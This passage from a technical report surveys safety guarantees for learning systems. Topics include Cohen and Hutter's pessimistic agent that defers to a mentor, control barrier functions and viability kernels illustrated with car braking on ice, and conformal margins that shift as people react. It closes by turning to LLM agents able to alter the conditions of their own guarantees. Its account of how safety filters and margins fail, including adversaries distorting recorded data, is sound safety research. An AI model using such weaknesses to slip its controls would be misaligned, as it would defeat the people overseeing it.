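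Suppose the car assigns 90 per cent probability to a model in which the roads are normal, 9 per cent to one in which they are slightly slippery, and 1 per cent to one in which driving on tram tracks permanently ends all reward. At β = 0.95 the car considers only the first two models. At β = 0.995 it also considers the third, so driving on tram tracks has a worst-case value of 0 and the car chooses something else.

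Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent hands decisions to the mentor at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. It also does so whenever every option has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

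Their main safety result concerns any event E that has not yet happened. For each E there is a "twin" of the true world that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. No observation before E can tell the two apart, so the agent can never rule the twin out in advance. If β is high enough to keep the twin among the models considered, causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. If w is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start, then

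P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

Nobody has to define E or recognise it when it happens. But if w is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999. An agent that takes such improbable worlds seriously will probably ask the mentor about many ordinary actions at first.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The true world is among the models in the agent's collection.
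- The collection also contains the twin for E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and E must be checkable within similar limits.
- Actual rewards never fall below some positive amount, so that a reward of 0 is worse than anything the agent really experiences.
- The mentor answers whenever the agent asks. To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, one also has to trust the mentor not to cause it.

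Computing the agent's choices is intractable unless the collection of models is very simple. The performance results hold only in the limit, so we can't tell from them how long the mentor will have to answer questions. The theorem also covers only events that have never happened before. If the mentor once drives on the tram tracks and nothing bad happens, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will stay off them.

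Cohen and Hutter also show that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take. But it can take some of the mentor's actions, including rare ones, more often than the mentor does. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Similarly, if a mentor passes close to pedestrians on one trip in a thousand, the car could do so on every trip.

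### Old data in a changing world

MOPO and MOReL both assume that the dynamics behind the recordings still hold when the agent acts. Their uncertainty estimates reflect how much data there is, not what has changed since it was recorded. Suppose a model fitted to a million recorded approaches to a crossing gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone steps out. The networks agree, so the uncertainty estimate u is close to 0. If pedestrians learn over the next year that the car always yields, and the chance rises to 1 in 100, u stays close to 0 and the planner scores the approach as before. *MOBODY* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty when the dynamics differ between two settings, but it learns from data recorded in both.

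A penalty probably does slow such changes, because it keeps the car's driving closer to that of the recorded drivers and so gives pedestrians less new behavior to react to. But u is computed for one state and action at a time. It may stay low at each stop for a pedestrian, because the recordings contain thousands of similar stops, even though the recorded drivers did not always stop as the car does. Cohen and Hutter's world models can depend on the entire history, so in principle they can represent pedestrians who learn. A causal model that includes trust as a variable can do so too.

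A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. If the shortcut were worth 15 instead of 10, it would score 7 with λ = 2 and beat the main road's 6. HALT is harder to outweigh, but a planner will still accept a small chance of it. Suppose HALT is worth −100 in total, and the shortcut has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of leading to HALT. The shortcut's expected value is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, which is more than the main road's 7.

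Neither method helps much if something other than the agent's own choice takes it outside the domain where its model is valid. When a road freezes or a crowd surrounds the car, every available action may be unfamiliar. MOPO then subtracts a similar amount from the reward for each action, and in MOReL every action leads to HALT. Cohen and Hutter's agent would ask its mentor, which helps if the mentor can answer in time. HALT also exists only in the model, so it doesn't stop the real car when it enters unknown territory. Stopping the car requires a limit on its actions that applies regardless of the planner's output, and control theory offers ways to derive such limits for machines whose motion engineers can model.

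## Can control theory keep a system inside the region where its guarantee holds?

Control engineers define a region of safe states, prove that at every state in it some available action keeps the machine inside, and override the planner whenever its proposed action would take the machine out. The proof holds for any planner, even one whose uncertainty estimates are wrong, but it depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves.

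### Regions that a system never leaves

A region is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Suppose the automated car is d metres from a stationary lorry, is travelling towards it at speed v, and can brake at a rate of up to a. The car has not hit the lorry as long as d ≥ 0. But the region d ≥ 0 isn't forward invariant, because a car one metre from the lorry and travelling towards it at 20 metres a second is in the region but can't brake hard enough to stay there.

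The viability kernel of a region is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system inside the region for ever. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed the theory of such sets. A car that brakes as hard as it can stops within v²/(2a), so if it can only brake, its viability kernel is the set of states with d ≥ v²/(2a). On a dry road with a = 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is in the kernel if it is at least 28.6 metres from the lorry.

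The discriminating kernel extends the viability kernel to systems with an opponent. It contains the states from which the controller can keep the system inside the region whatever the opponent does within its limits. Suppose the car, which can brake at 7 metres per second squared, is following another vehicle and both are travelling at 20 metres a second. If the vehicle in front is certain to keep its speed, any gap is safe because the car can match it. If the vehicle in front may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of 20²/14 − 20²/16, or about 3.6 metres.

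This small figure depends on whether the controller or its opponent moves first. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) lets the controller respond to the opponent's choice, because a controller that always knows the system's state can detect the effect of that choice immediately. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes that a different set, the leadership kernel, applies if the controller can't see the opponent's current action. A real car reacts late, and the RSS rule for following distances accounts for this. With a half-second delay, the car needs a gap of 13.6 metres.

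### From a region to a condition on each action

A controller doesn't have to plan the whole journey to stay in a region. It can check each action against a control barrier function, a function h of the system's state that is non-negative on the safe region and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, consider systems whose state x changes as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The action has to satisfy

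L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part that happens whatever the controller does, and L_g h · u is the part due to its action, u. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This means h must not fall when the system is on the boundary, where h = 0, but may fall quickly when the system is well inside the region. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region, at least one available action satisfies the condition. Ames and colleagues prove that the region is then forward invariant under any controller that always satisfies the condition and doesn't change its action too abruptly as the state changes.

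For the car, h = d − v²/(2a) is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If u is the braking rate, h changes at the rate −v + (v/a)u. Some earlier methods required that h never fall, so the car would have to brake fully whenever it was moving towards the lorry, even from a mile away.

Suppose the car is doing 20 metres a second and is 40 metres from the lorry on a dry road, and the engineers choose α(h) = h:

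1. The stopping distance is 20²/(2 × 7) = 28.6 metres, so h is 11.4.
2. The condition is −20 + (20/7)u ≥ −11.4.
3. The car must therefore brake at 3.0 metres per second squared or harder.

A safety filter applies this condition to the planner's proposals and changes each one as little as possible. If the planner proposes no braking, the filter brakes at 3.0, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 5 unchanged. Finding the nearest permitted action is a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. Ames and colleagues also add goals such as a preferred cruising speed, which the program can relax when they conflict with safety.

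The choice of α determines when the filter intervenes. With α(h) = h, a car doing 20 metres a second has to start braking 48.6 metres from the lorry. With α(h) = h/2 it has to start at 68.6 metres, and with α(h) = 2h it can wait until 38.6 metres but must then brake harder. All three keep the car from hitting the lorry if the brakes work as modelled.

### The same filter on ice

Suppose the car is on ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance from 20 metres a second is then 100 metres, so at 40 metres from the lorry it is outside the kernel. If the filter is still set to a = 7, it computes that the car has 11.4 metres to spare and commands braking at 3.0. The tyres deliver only 2, and the car hits the lorry at √(20² − 2 × 2 × 40) = 15.5 metres a second, or 56 kilometres an hour. The computed h stays positive for the first 16 metres of the slide, so a monitor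 that checked only h would raise no alarm until then.

At 40 metres the car is already braking as hard as the ice allows, so the filter has to be corrected earlier to prevent the crash. The table shows what happens if the car approaches from far away at 20 metres a second and the planner never brakes.

| Braking rate set in the filter | Road | Filter starts braking at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
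| 7 | Dry | 48.6 m | Car stops short of the lorry |
| 7 | Ice | 48.6 m | Car hits the lorry at about 15 m/s |
| 2 | Ice | 120 m | Car stops short of the lorry |
| 2 | Dry | 120 m | Car stops short, having braked 71 m earlier than necessary |

A wet road causes the same problem as ice, to a lesser degree. *Vehicle Dynamics Control for Simultaneous Optimization of Tire Emissions and Performance* (2025) gives peak friction coefficients of 0.9 for dry asphalt and 0.5 for wet, which allow braking at up to about 8.8 and 4.9 metres per second squared. The stopping distance on a wet road is therefore at least 40.8 metres, so a car 40 metres away would be just outside the kernel.

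The kernel also depends on which actions the model includes. A car that can't stop on ice may still steer round the lorry. If the tyres can push it sideways at 2 metres per second squared, it moves 3 metres to the side in 1.7 seconds, while travelling 35 metres forward. It needs another 3 metres to stop sliding sideways, so with about 6 metres of clear road beside it, the car is still inside the kernel at 40 metres. In a model that includes only the brakes, this state would be outside the kernel.

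### Which domain conditions can a controller make invariant?

It depends on who can change the condition. If the car controls it, as with its own speed, engineers can make the allowed range invariant. To keep the car below 25 metres a second, they can use the barrier function h = 25 − v, and the car only needs to be able to ease off the accelerator. The same approach works for staying in a lane or out of a mapped area, as long as the engineers' model of the car's motion is accurate.

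If the car only influences the condition, its engineers need a limit on how far the condition can shift in response. Suppose pedestrians at first step out only when the car is at least 35 metres away, then accept smaller gaps as they come to trust it. The car can't keep the gap at 35 metres, but it can still stop in time if it holds v² below 14 times the gap. If the engineers know that the smallest gap shrinks by at most a metre a month, they can lower the car's speed in step, reaching 16.7 metres a second by the time the gap is 20 metres. Without such a limit, they would have to allow for somebody stepping out 5 metres ahead tomorrow, and slow the car to about 8.4 metres a second today. The next section covers the statistical problem of estimating the limit from data.

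A car can't control whether the road freezes. If engineers used road friction as h, L_g h would be zero everywhere. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) points out that such an h is not a control barrier function, and engineers can't use it directly to design a safe controller. They can only keep the car in states from which it could cope if the road froze at that moment. If the car can see 40 metres ahead, it can safely drive at up to 23.7 metres a second on a road that is certain to be dry, but only 12.6 on one that may be icy.

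With advance warning, a system gives up less performance to keep its reserve. A car that learns of an icy patch 17 metres before reaching it can slow from 20 to 12.6 metres a second on the dry road, so it doesn't need to drive slowly everywhere. The car's own sensors are poorly suited to giving this warning. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) explains that maximum friction can be observed only when the tyres are at the limits of their grip, and suggests that connected vehicles could share their measurements in a database. The warning would then depend on another car having recently braked or cornered hard in the same place.

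The reserve also assumes a worst case. If the ice is so slippery that the car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the safe speed limit falls from 12.6 to 8.9 metres per second. The guarantee no longer requires a dry road, but it still requires that friction never falls below the minimum the engineers chose.

### Wrong models, uncertain states and hostile agents

Researchers have extended barrier functions to situations where the model or the measurements are wrong. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, treats models with unknown constants, such as a car's air resistance. The controller estimates these constants as the system runs, and gives safety more weight in adjusting the estimates when the system is near the edge of the safe region. Kamaldar proves that this region stays forward invariant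 even if the estimates never become accurate. The method was tested in simulation on a car with adaptive cruise control and unknown drag, a robot pushed by an unknown drift, and a drone flying through a narrow gate in an unknown crosswind.

The proof assumes that the unknown quantities are constant, that the engineers know an upper limit on their size, and that the effect of the controls is known exactly. But crosswinds and friction can change within seconds. Ice fits the assumptions even less well, because it changes the effect of the brakes, which the method takes as known.

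Uncertainty about the state is a separate problem, since a filter that has the wrong distance to the lorry will compute the wrong h. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a safety margin to the condition. In its simplest form, the right side becomes

−α(h) + γ₁ |L_g h| + γ₂ |L_g h|²

where the engineers choose γ₁ and γ₂. An error in the estimated state leads to an error in the action. If that error is at most γ₁, the original region stays forward invariant. If it is larger, say D, the system may leave the region, but with α(h) = h it stays where h ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂).

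If γ₁ is 0.5 and γ₂ is 0.25, the car now has to brake at 4.2 m/s² instead of 3.0 m/s² when it is 40 metres from the lorry on a dry road. At this speed, misjudging the distance by a metre changes the required braking by 0.35 m/s², so the filter can tolerate an error of about 1.4 metres. If the braking is wrong by 1.5 m/s², the guarantee becomes h ≥ −1. The car may then pass the boundary by up to a metre, so the engineers should place the boundary at least a metre in front of the lorry.

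The engineers need to know the size of the error in advance only to calculate how far the system may stray. However, the proof that a suitable controller exists assumes no limits on the action. At 28.6 metres, where h = 0, the car would have to brake at 8.2, but its brakes can manage only 7. The engineers can fix this by setting a to 5.5 in h. At 20 metres a second, the car then has to brake at only 6.9 on the boundary, but the boundary moves out to 36.4 metres.

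Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, argue that constant margins make a robot too cautious, so they adjust γ₁ and γ₂ as it moves. They tested this outdoors on a tracked robot that estimated its position from cameras and motion sensors. Such estimates become less certain between satellite fixes. The controller samples random states within the error limit, calculates how much its action would change, and picks the margins that let the robot stray least. In their trials this worked better than earlier versions of the method. Because the controller samples only some states, it can miss the worst one, so the theorem doesn't fully cover the program that ran on the robot. The method also relies on the position system to give a correct limit on its own error, which it may not do if a sensor is spoofed.

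Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, considers groups of machines, some of them hostile. The hostile agents always push as hard as they can towards a violation, and the others choose actions that satisfy the barrier condition despite this. The paper also accounts for the computer updating its action at intervals. A car moving at 20 metres a second that updates its action every tenth of a second travels 2 metres between updates, so the condition needs a margin that grows with the interval.

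Usevitch gives proofs but no tests. The proofs assume that every agent's strength is limited and that the friendly agents know the state of the whole system. The condition has a term for each hostile agent, so the friendly agents must know who is hostile or count everyone outside their own group as hostile. Even then, a suitable barrier function exists only if the friendly agents are strong enough to counter the hostile ones. The insurance fraudster, for example, puts the car outside its discriminating kernel as soon as he swerves in.

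### When the brakes are not strong enough

The function h = d − v²/(2a) works because it includes the limit on the brakes, which the more obvious choice, h = d, leaves out. With h = d, L_g h is zero because braking changes the distance only through the speed. The usual remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice. With α(h) = h, the first application gives v ≤ d, and the second, applied to d − v, gives u ≥ 2v − d. At 30 metres a second, this first requires braking at 60 metres, but the car needs 64.3 metres to stop.

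Ames and colleagues wrote in 2016 that designing barrier functions for such cases under limits on the action was an open question. Safari and Hoagg (2026) offer one solution in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*. Their controller always keeps a plan that ends in a backup set, a region where the engineers already know how to keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, this could be standing still on the hard shoulder. The controller improves the plan as it goes, and they prove that it can always find a permitted action if it starts with a valid plan. In 100 trials with a wheeled robot among dense obstacles, it never broke a safety constraint, and it reached its goal more often than three alternatives did. The proof is stronger evidence than the trials, provided the backup set is safe, because 100 trials without a violation can't rule out a failure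 rate of 3 per cent.

Stopping is sometimes unsafe. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital robot in a corridor when staff arrive with stretchers that fill its width. The stretchers move at 3.0 metres a second and the robot at no more than 2.85, so it cannot safely stop or outrun them. It has to turn into a side room and wait. The paper's safety filter simulates a library of manoeuvres, such as stopping, reversing, swerving and entering nearby rooms, over the next 7.2 seconds. Of those that stay safe, it chooses the one that leaves the widest range of actions open.

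The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases, and the best alternative method did so in 14. Part of that gap arose because the methods with a single fallback could only send the robot back the way it came. A version that chose whichever manoeuvre in the same library required the least change to the planner's proposal succeeded in 1 case. Changing each proposal as little as possible can therefore leave the robot with too little room to manoeuvre a few seconds later.

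In 12 of the 100 cases, Kim and colleagues' robot still collided with something or had no permitted action left. Their filter guarantees safety only for the seconds it simulates, unless every manoeuvre ends in a region known to be safe for ever. When no manoeuvre is safe, the filter uses the least bad one. It also predicts the outcome of each manoeuvre from the robot's current model of its surroundings, so on ice it would need an up-to-date friction estimate.

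Two safety conditions can also require different braking. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) studies a car with ice under the wheels on one side only. Braking as hard as the grip allows on each side makes the car spin, so the controller has to ease the brakes on the side with better grip, which lengthens the stopping distance. The engineers would then need a smaller a in h than they would get from the average grip or from a test on an evenly slippery road.

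### Computing the kernel, and learning it instead

When there is no formula like v²/(2a), engineers can compute the kernel on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points. Kim and colleagues computed the kernel for an example with four variables, which would need 100 million points at this resolution. Their highway car has eight variables and would need 10¹⁶ points, and their quadrotor drone has twelve and would need 10²⁴. At a billion points a second, a computer would need 116 days to go through the highway car's grid once and over 30 million years for the drone's.

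Engineers can instead use simpler shapes to compute a smaller region inside the kernel, as *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) does. A controller that keeps the system in this smaller region is still safe, but it also rules out some safe states. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) describes similar approximations for the discriminating kernel. These methods work best for linear systems, so they are less suited to a skidding car, whose dynamics are nonlinear.

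Every such approximation and every allowance for error makes the system more cautious. Kamaldar notes that as engineers allow for more uncertainty, the set of certified actions shrinks and can become empty even when a safe action exists. The filter then gives no guidance when the planner most needs correcting. Caution also slows ordinary trips. If the car always allows for ice and can see 40 metres ahead, a 10-kilometre trip takes 13 minutes instead of 7, and its makers will be tempted to raise a.

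Another way to avoid the computation is to train a neural network to serve as h. Training makes the barrier condition hold at most or all of the states in the training data, but forward invariance requires it everywhere on the boundary. Suppose the network places the boundary for a speed of 20 metres a second at 27 metres from the lorry instead of 28.6. The filter then lets the car get so close that it hits the lorry at 4.7 metres a second even with full braking. Engineers therefore have to prove separately that the trained network satisfies the condition throughout the region, which also becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

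Test drives with a cautious planner can't replace that proof, because a cautious planner seldom comes near the boundary. The filter would hold a faster planner there much of the time.

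## Can a certificate be carried over when the system's policy changes?

Engineers designing a car's safety filter have to decide how much room it should leave around a pedestrian. They can derive a braking distance from physics, but they have to estimate from recordings how far people stray from their predicted positions. If that estimate changes how the car drives, people may react differently, and the estimate may no longer hold.

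### A margin from recorded errors

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a margin. Suppose the car predicts each pedestrian's path, and engineers record the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each of 19 encounters. They sort the 19 errors and use the 18th smallest as the margin. If the next encounter resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin at least 18 times in 20, or 90 per cent of the time, however poor the predictions are.

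The argument requires the 20 encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that recordings of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with encounters in which the car accelerates. Someone who strolls in front of a slow car may run or turn back in front of a fast one. Measuring again doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a new margin, which changes the car's driving again.

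### Enlarging the margin before each change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues carry the guarantee from one policy to the next as follows:

1. The engineers start with a margin so large that it is safe under any policy the car may use.
2. They deploy the car with this margin and record many encounters.
3. They calculate from the recordings the margin that pedestrians actually needed.
4. They limit how far the next policy can move a pedestrian. If the car's controls change by at most Δ at any moment, a pedestrian's position changes by at most βΔ, where β measures how strongly people react.
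5. They add βΔ to the measured margin, plan with the result, and return to step 2.

Suppose the car uses a margin of 2.4 metres and the recordings show that 1.2 would have been enough. The next plan changes the car's speed by at most 0.4 metres a second, and β is 0.5. A pedestrian may then end up to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 metres from where they would have been, so the new margin is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 metres. Every encounter that stayed within 1.2 metres under the old policy stays within 1.4 under the new one, so the guarantee carries over.

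The size of the policy change depends on the new margin, which in turn depends on the size of the policy change. The engineers can search for the smallest margin that satisfies both, or they can use a limit L_U on how much the planner changes its controls per metre of margin. With κ = βL_U, a measured margin q below the current margin r gives a next margin of

(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

If L_U is 0.4 in the example, κ is 0.2 and the formula again gives 1.4 metres. The table continues the example, assuming that pedestrians stray 10 centimetres further for every metre the car cuts from its margin.

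| Round | Margin in use | Margin needed | Next margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 m | 1.20 m | 1.40 m |
| 2 | 1.40 m | 1.30 m | 1.32 m |
| 3 | 1.32 m | 1.31 m | 1.31 m |

Engineers who simply adopted the measured 1.2 metres would find that pedestrians now needed 1.32.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin converges, apart from an error that shrinks with larger samples, if the need changes by at most κ metres per metre of margin and κ is below 1/3. They also assume that some margin matches the need it produces. Each round multiplies the distance from the final margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 0.5 for κ = 0.2 and 3 for κ = 0.6. In rounds where the margin shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 whenever κ is. A car that starts with a large margin may therefore settle even when κ is between 1/3 and 1. The guarantee for each round holds without convergence,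 but only if the planner finds a route that keeps the margin.

### How many encounters each round takes

A sample may be unrepresentative, so the method bases the margin on a slightly larger error than the target requires. With 1,000 encounters, it uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th. The engineers can then be 95 per cent confident that the margin covers at least 90 per cent of encounters under the recorded policy. That confidence applies to each round separately. Over twenty rounds, the proven upper limit on the chance of at least one misleading sample reaches 100 per cent, so the engineers would need a higher confidence level in each round.

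A 90 per cent guarantee is also weak for a car, and with this correction stronger guarantees need far more data. At 95 per cent confidence, the method needs about 150 encounters per round to cover 90 per cent of cases, 15,000 to cover 99 per cent, and 1.5 million to cover 99.9 per cent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of robots and uses a sharper rule that needs only about 3,000 runs for 99.9 per cent. Even with that rule, a guarantee of at most one failure in a million encounters would take about 3 million encounters per round.

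The guarantee can apply to a whole team, for example that at least four of five robots track a target to within a set error. This avoids treating the robots' errors as independent, since robots on the same mission affect one another's errors.

### Simulated pedestrians and drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method in two simulations with a target of 90 per cent. In the first, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, a reaction the car's predictions ignored. The margin started large and settled at about 0.78, compared with the minimum distance of 0.8 that the car had to keep from the pedestrian. The pedestrian stayed within the margin at the target rate throughout.

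Recalibrating without the allowance for the policy change made coverage, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the margin, fall almost to zero in the early rounds. It recovered only once the margin had stabilised. Rules that kept the first measured value used a margin of about 0.54, and their coverage also collapsed. These failures voided the certificate but didn't necessarily cause collisions, since the car's approach always pushed the pedestrian away. People who step closer because they trust the car would be a harder test.

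In the second simulation, a drone used a barrier function to keep its distance from five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 by the fifth, while its score for progress towards the goal rose from 1.6 to 2.68. The margin settled even though κ was 0.6, too high for the convergence theorem to apply. None of the four rules tested led to a collision, including those without the allowance. The other drones had learned to fly among cautious neighbours and reacted little to changes in the margin. The test therefore shows that the method can reduce an excessive margin, but not that the allowance was needed.

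Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate and redeploy, but they begin without a margin and add no allowance for the next change. They prove that the process converges if two factors multiply to less than 1: how much the margin changes when the data shift, and how much the data shift when the margin changes. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6 per cent better than with other conformal methods. Their safety target applies to the stable distribution, so it gives no assurance about the rounds before the distribution stabilises. Other methods guarantee only a long-run average, so a car could fail on all of its first hundred trips out of a thousand and still meet a 90 per cent average.

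### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the change in policy itself. They combine a policy whose risk is acceptable with a new one that performs better but is untested. The combined policy gives each action the new policy's probability, capped at c times the safe policy's, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They estimate the combined policy's risk from the safe policy's records, reweighted by how much more or less often it takes each action than the safe policy does.

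Suppose a car passes pedestrians at low, medium or high speed, and records show that 1, 5 and 20 per cent of these passes, respectively, are unsafe.

| Policy | Slow | Medium | Fast | Unsafe passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Cap c = 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 4.7% |
| Cap c = 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 5.8% |
| New policy, no cap | 10% | 30% | 60% | 13.6% |

If the engineers tolerate 5 per cent, a cap of 2 looks acceptable but a cap of 5 doesn't. The method also counts the next pass as unsafe and gives it the largest weight any pass could have. With 1,000 records, this adds 0.6 points at c = 2, which rules out that cap. With 10,000, it adds less than 0.1, so the cap is allowed. The search starts from the safest cap and stops at the first one that fails. The guarantee holds on average, with an extra term that grows if replacing a single record would change the chosen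 cap. The theorem doesn't fully cover the program, because the program approximates the weights.

Prinster and colleagues report three experiments:

- **Medical answers.** A related method filtered claims from a language model's answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target, and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.
- **Choosing training data.** On three datasets, the capped policy kept violations of a constraint at the 20 per cent target while its prediction errors fell. In some cases it ended with smaller errors than the uncapped policy.
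- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences for an artificial test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, over 80 per cent of its proposals soon became infeasible. Moderate caps gave slightly better results than none, apparently because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The last result came with tolerances above 60 per cent, which make sense for a laboratory screening molecules but not for a car. The method also assumes that the environment is stationary. It doesn't require a model of how pedestrians react to a fast pass, but they must keep reacting as they did in the records. If a year of faster passes makes them bolder or more nervous, the 1, 5 and 20 per cent figures are out of date.

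### What feedback costs in data

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* studies how much data a guarantee needs at a performatively stable point, where retraining no longer changes the predictor. It measures feedback by L, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. Suppose engineers calibrate a predictor on fresh data gathered while it is in use, and the predictor is at distance d from the stable one. Its prediction sets then contain the truth at the stable point with probability at least 1 − α − Ld, where α is the target error rate. If α is 10 per cent, L is 0.5 and d is 0.04, this lower bound is 88 per cent.

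The amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as large at L = 0.5 as without feedback, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. In the festival example, suppose attendance without a forecast is 10.1 thousand instead of 10 thousand. If each thousand in the forecast attracts another 500 people (L = 0.5), the stable forecast rises from 20 thousand to 20.2 thousand. If each thousand attracts another 900 (L = 0.9), it rises from 100 thousand to 101 thousand, so feedback has multiplied the original error by ten. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold to compensate takes 100 times as much data.

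In the paper's simulations, the sample size needed to come within 2 points of the target, estimated from a fitted line, was about 200 without feedback and 1,300 at L = 0.7. The increase is less than elevenfold because part of the required sample doesn't depend on feedback. In a test on real credit data with simulated gaming, calibration on old records fell well below its 90 per cent target as gaming increased. Retraining and then recalibrating stayed close to the target, but with much wider intervals.

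If L is 1 or more, no amount of data is enough, because for any method there is an environment with that much feedback where its prediction sets either miss the target or exclude nothing. The paper therefore advises estimating L in pilot deployments and, if it is too large, reducing how strongly the predictor affects decisions.

### Where a limit on people's reactions can come from

The margin method and the equilibrium result replace an assumption about how people behave with a limit on how much their behaviour can change, and that limit still has to be justified. Prinster and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the response to each action doesn't change at all, which also needs justification.

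For some systems, the limit can be calculated from measurable quantities. In a lending example from *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the greatest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by at most 20 percentage points, and no hundredth of the scale holds more than 3 per cent of applicants, the density is at most 3 and L is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The lender then needs about six times as much data as it would without feedback.

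A useful β is harder to find for pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β from limits on how much each step of the pedestrian's motion depends on the previous step and on the car, but this β grows quickly with the length of the encounter. If a difference between two paths can grow by 5 per cent a step, one factor in β is 209 after 50 steps and 2,610 after 100. They suggest instead estimating β by trying several margins, recording how the car and the pedestrians respond, and using the steepest change between any two trials. If the estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, confidence in the guarantee drops from 95 to 90 per cent.

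In a simulator, engineers can replay the same pedestrian against two policies, but on a street they can only compare groups of people. Individuals may also react abruptly. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is doing less than 5 metres a second and otherwise waits. After five seconds of walking, the two responses are about 7 metres apart. Trials at 4.5 and 5.5 metres a second give an estimated β of 7, but trials at 4.9 and 5.1 give 35. If the estimate keeps growing as the trial speeds get closer together, no finite β exists for that person. However, people have different cutoffs, so the margin that covers 90 per cent of them may still change smoothly. A limit on how fast that margin changes would be enough for the guarantee, and engineers can estimate it from groups.

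The engineers can also check the limit, β, in each round. In the example, the measured margin is 1.2 metres, the policy change is 0.4 and β is assumed to be 0.5, so the next recordings should show that the car needs a margin of at most 1.4 metres. If they show that it needs 1.5 metres, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the true β is at least 0.75. But the engineers learn this only after the car has driven with too small a margin.

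The allowance does not cover slow habituation. If the policy stays the same, Δ is 0 and the method adds nothing, yet pedestrians may go on learning that the car always yields. Engineers could keep the policy fixed in 19 pilot neighbourhoods for a year and measure how much the needed margin grows in each. If a twentieth neighbourhood is exchangeable with these, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that its growth will be no more than the largest of the 19. This is conformal prediction again, applied to neighbourhoods instead of encounters. The bound would fail if a news report or another company's cars changed attitudes everywhere at once.

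None of these estimates limits an adversary, who can choose to react far more strongly than anyone in the recordings. Adversaries can also distort the recordings. With 1,000 encounters, the method ignores the 61 largest errors, so 62 people who behave wildly enough can make the margin as large as they like and leave the car unable to move. Others can behave normally until the margin has shrunk and then step out. Engineers can guard against this by setting a minimum margin based on how far a person can move before the car stops, and never letting the data reduce it. If a person can move at up to 3 metres a second and the car takes two seconds to stop, that minimum is 6 metres, which rules out most of the reduction the recordings would have allowed.

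## Can an operating domain be held for AI agents on open computer systems?

An AI agent on a computer network can change the conditions its own safety guarantee depends on with one command, whereas an automated car changes its surroundings slowly, as people get used to it, and can't change how well its tyres grip the road. The agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that look something up or act, for example by making a bank transfer. A control program gives the model its instructions and a record of its earlier steps, the model chooses the next tool, and this repeats until the model decides the task is complete. *Sapien* (2026) describes general-purpose agents that handle a wide range of tasks that users state in ordinary language.

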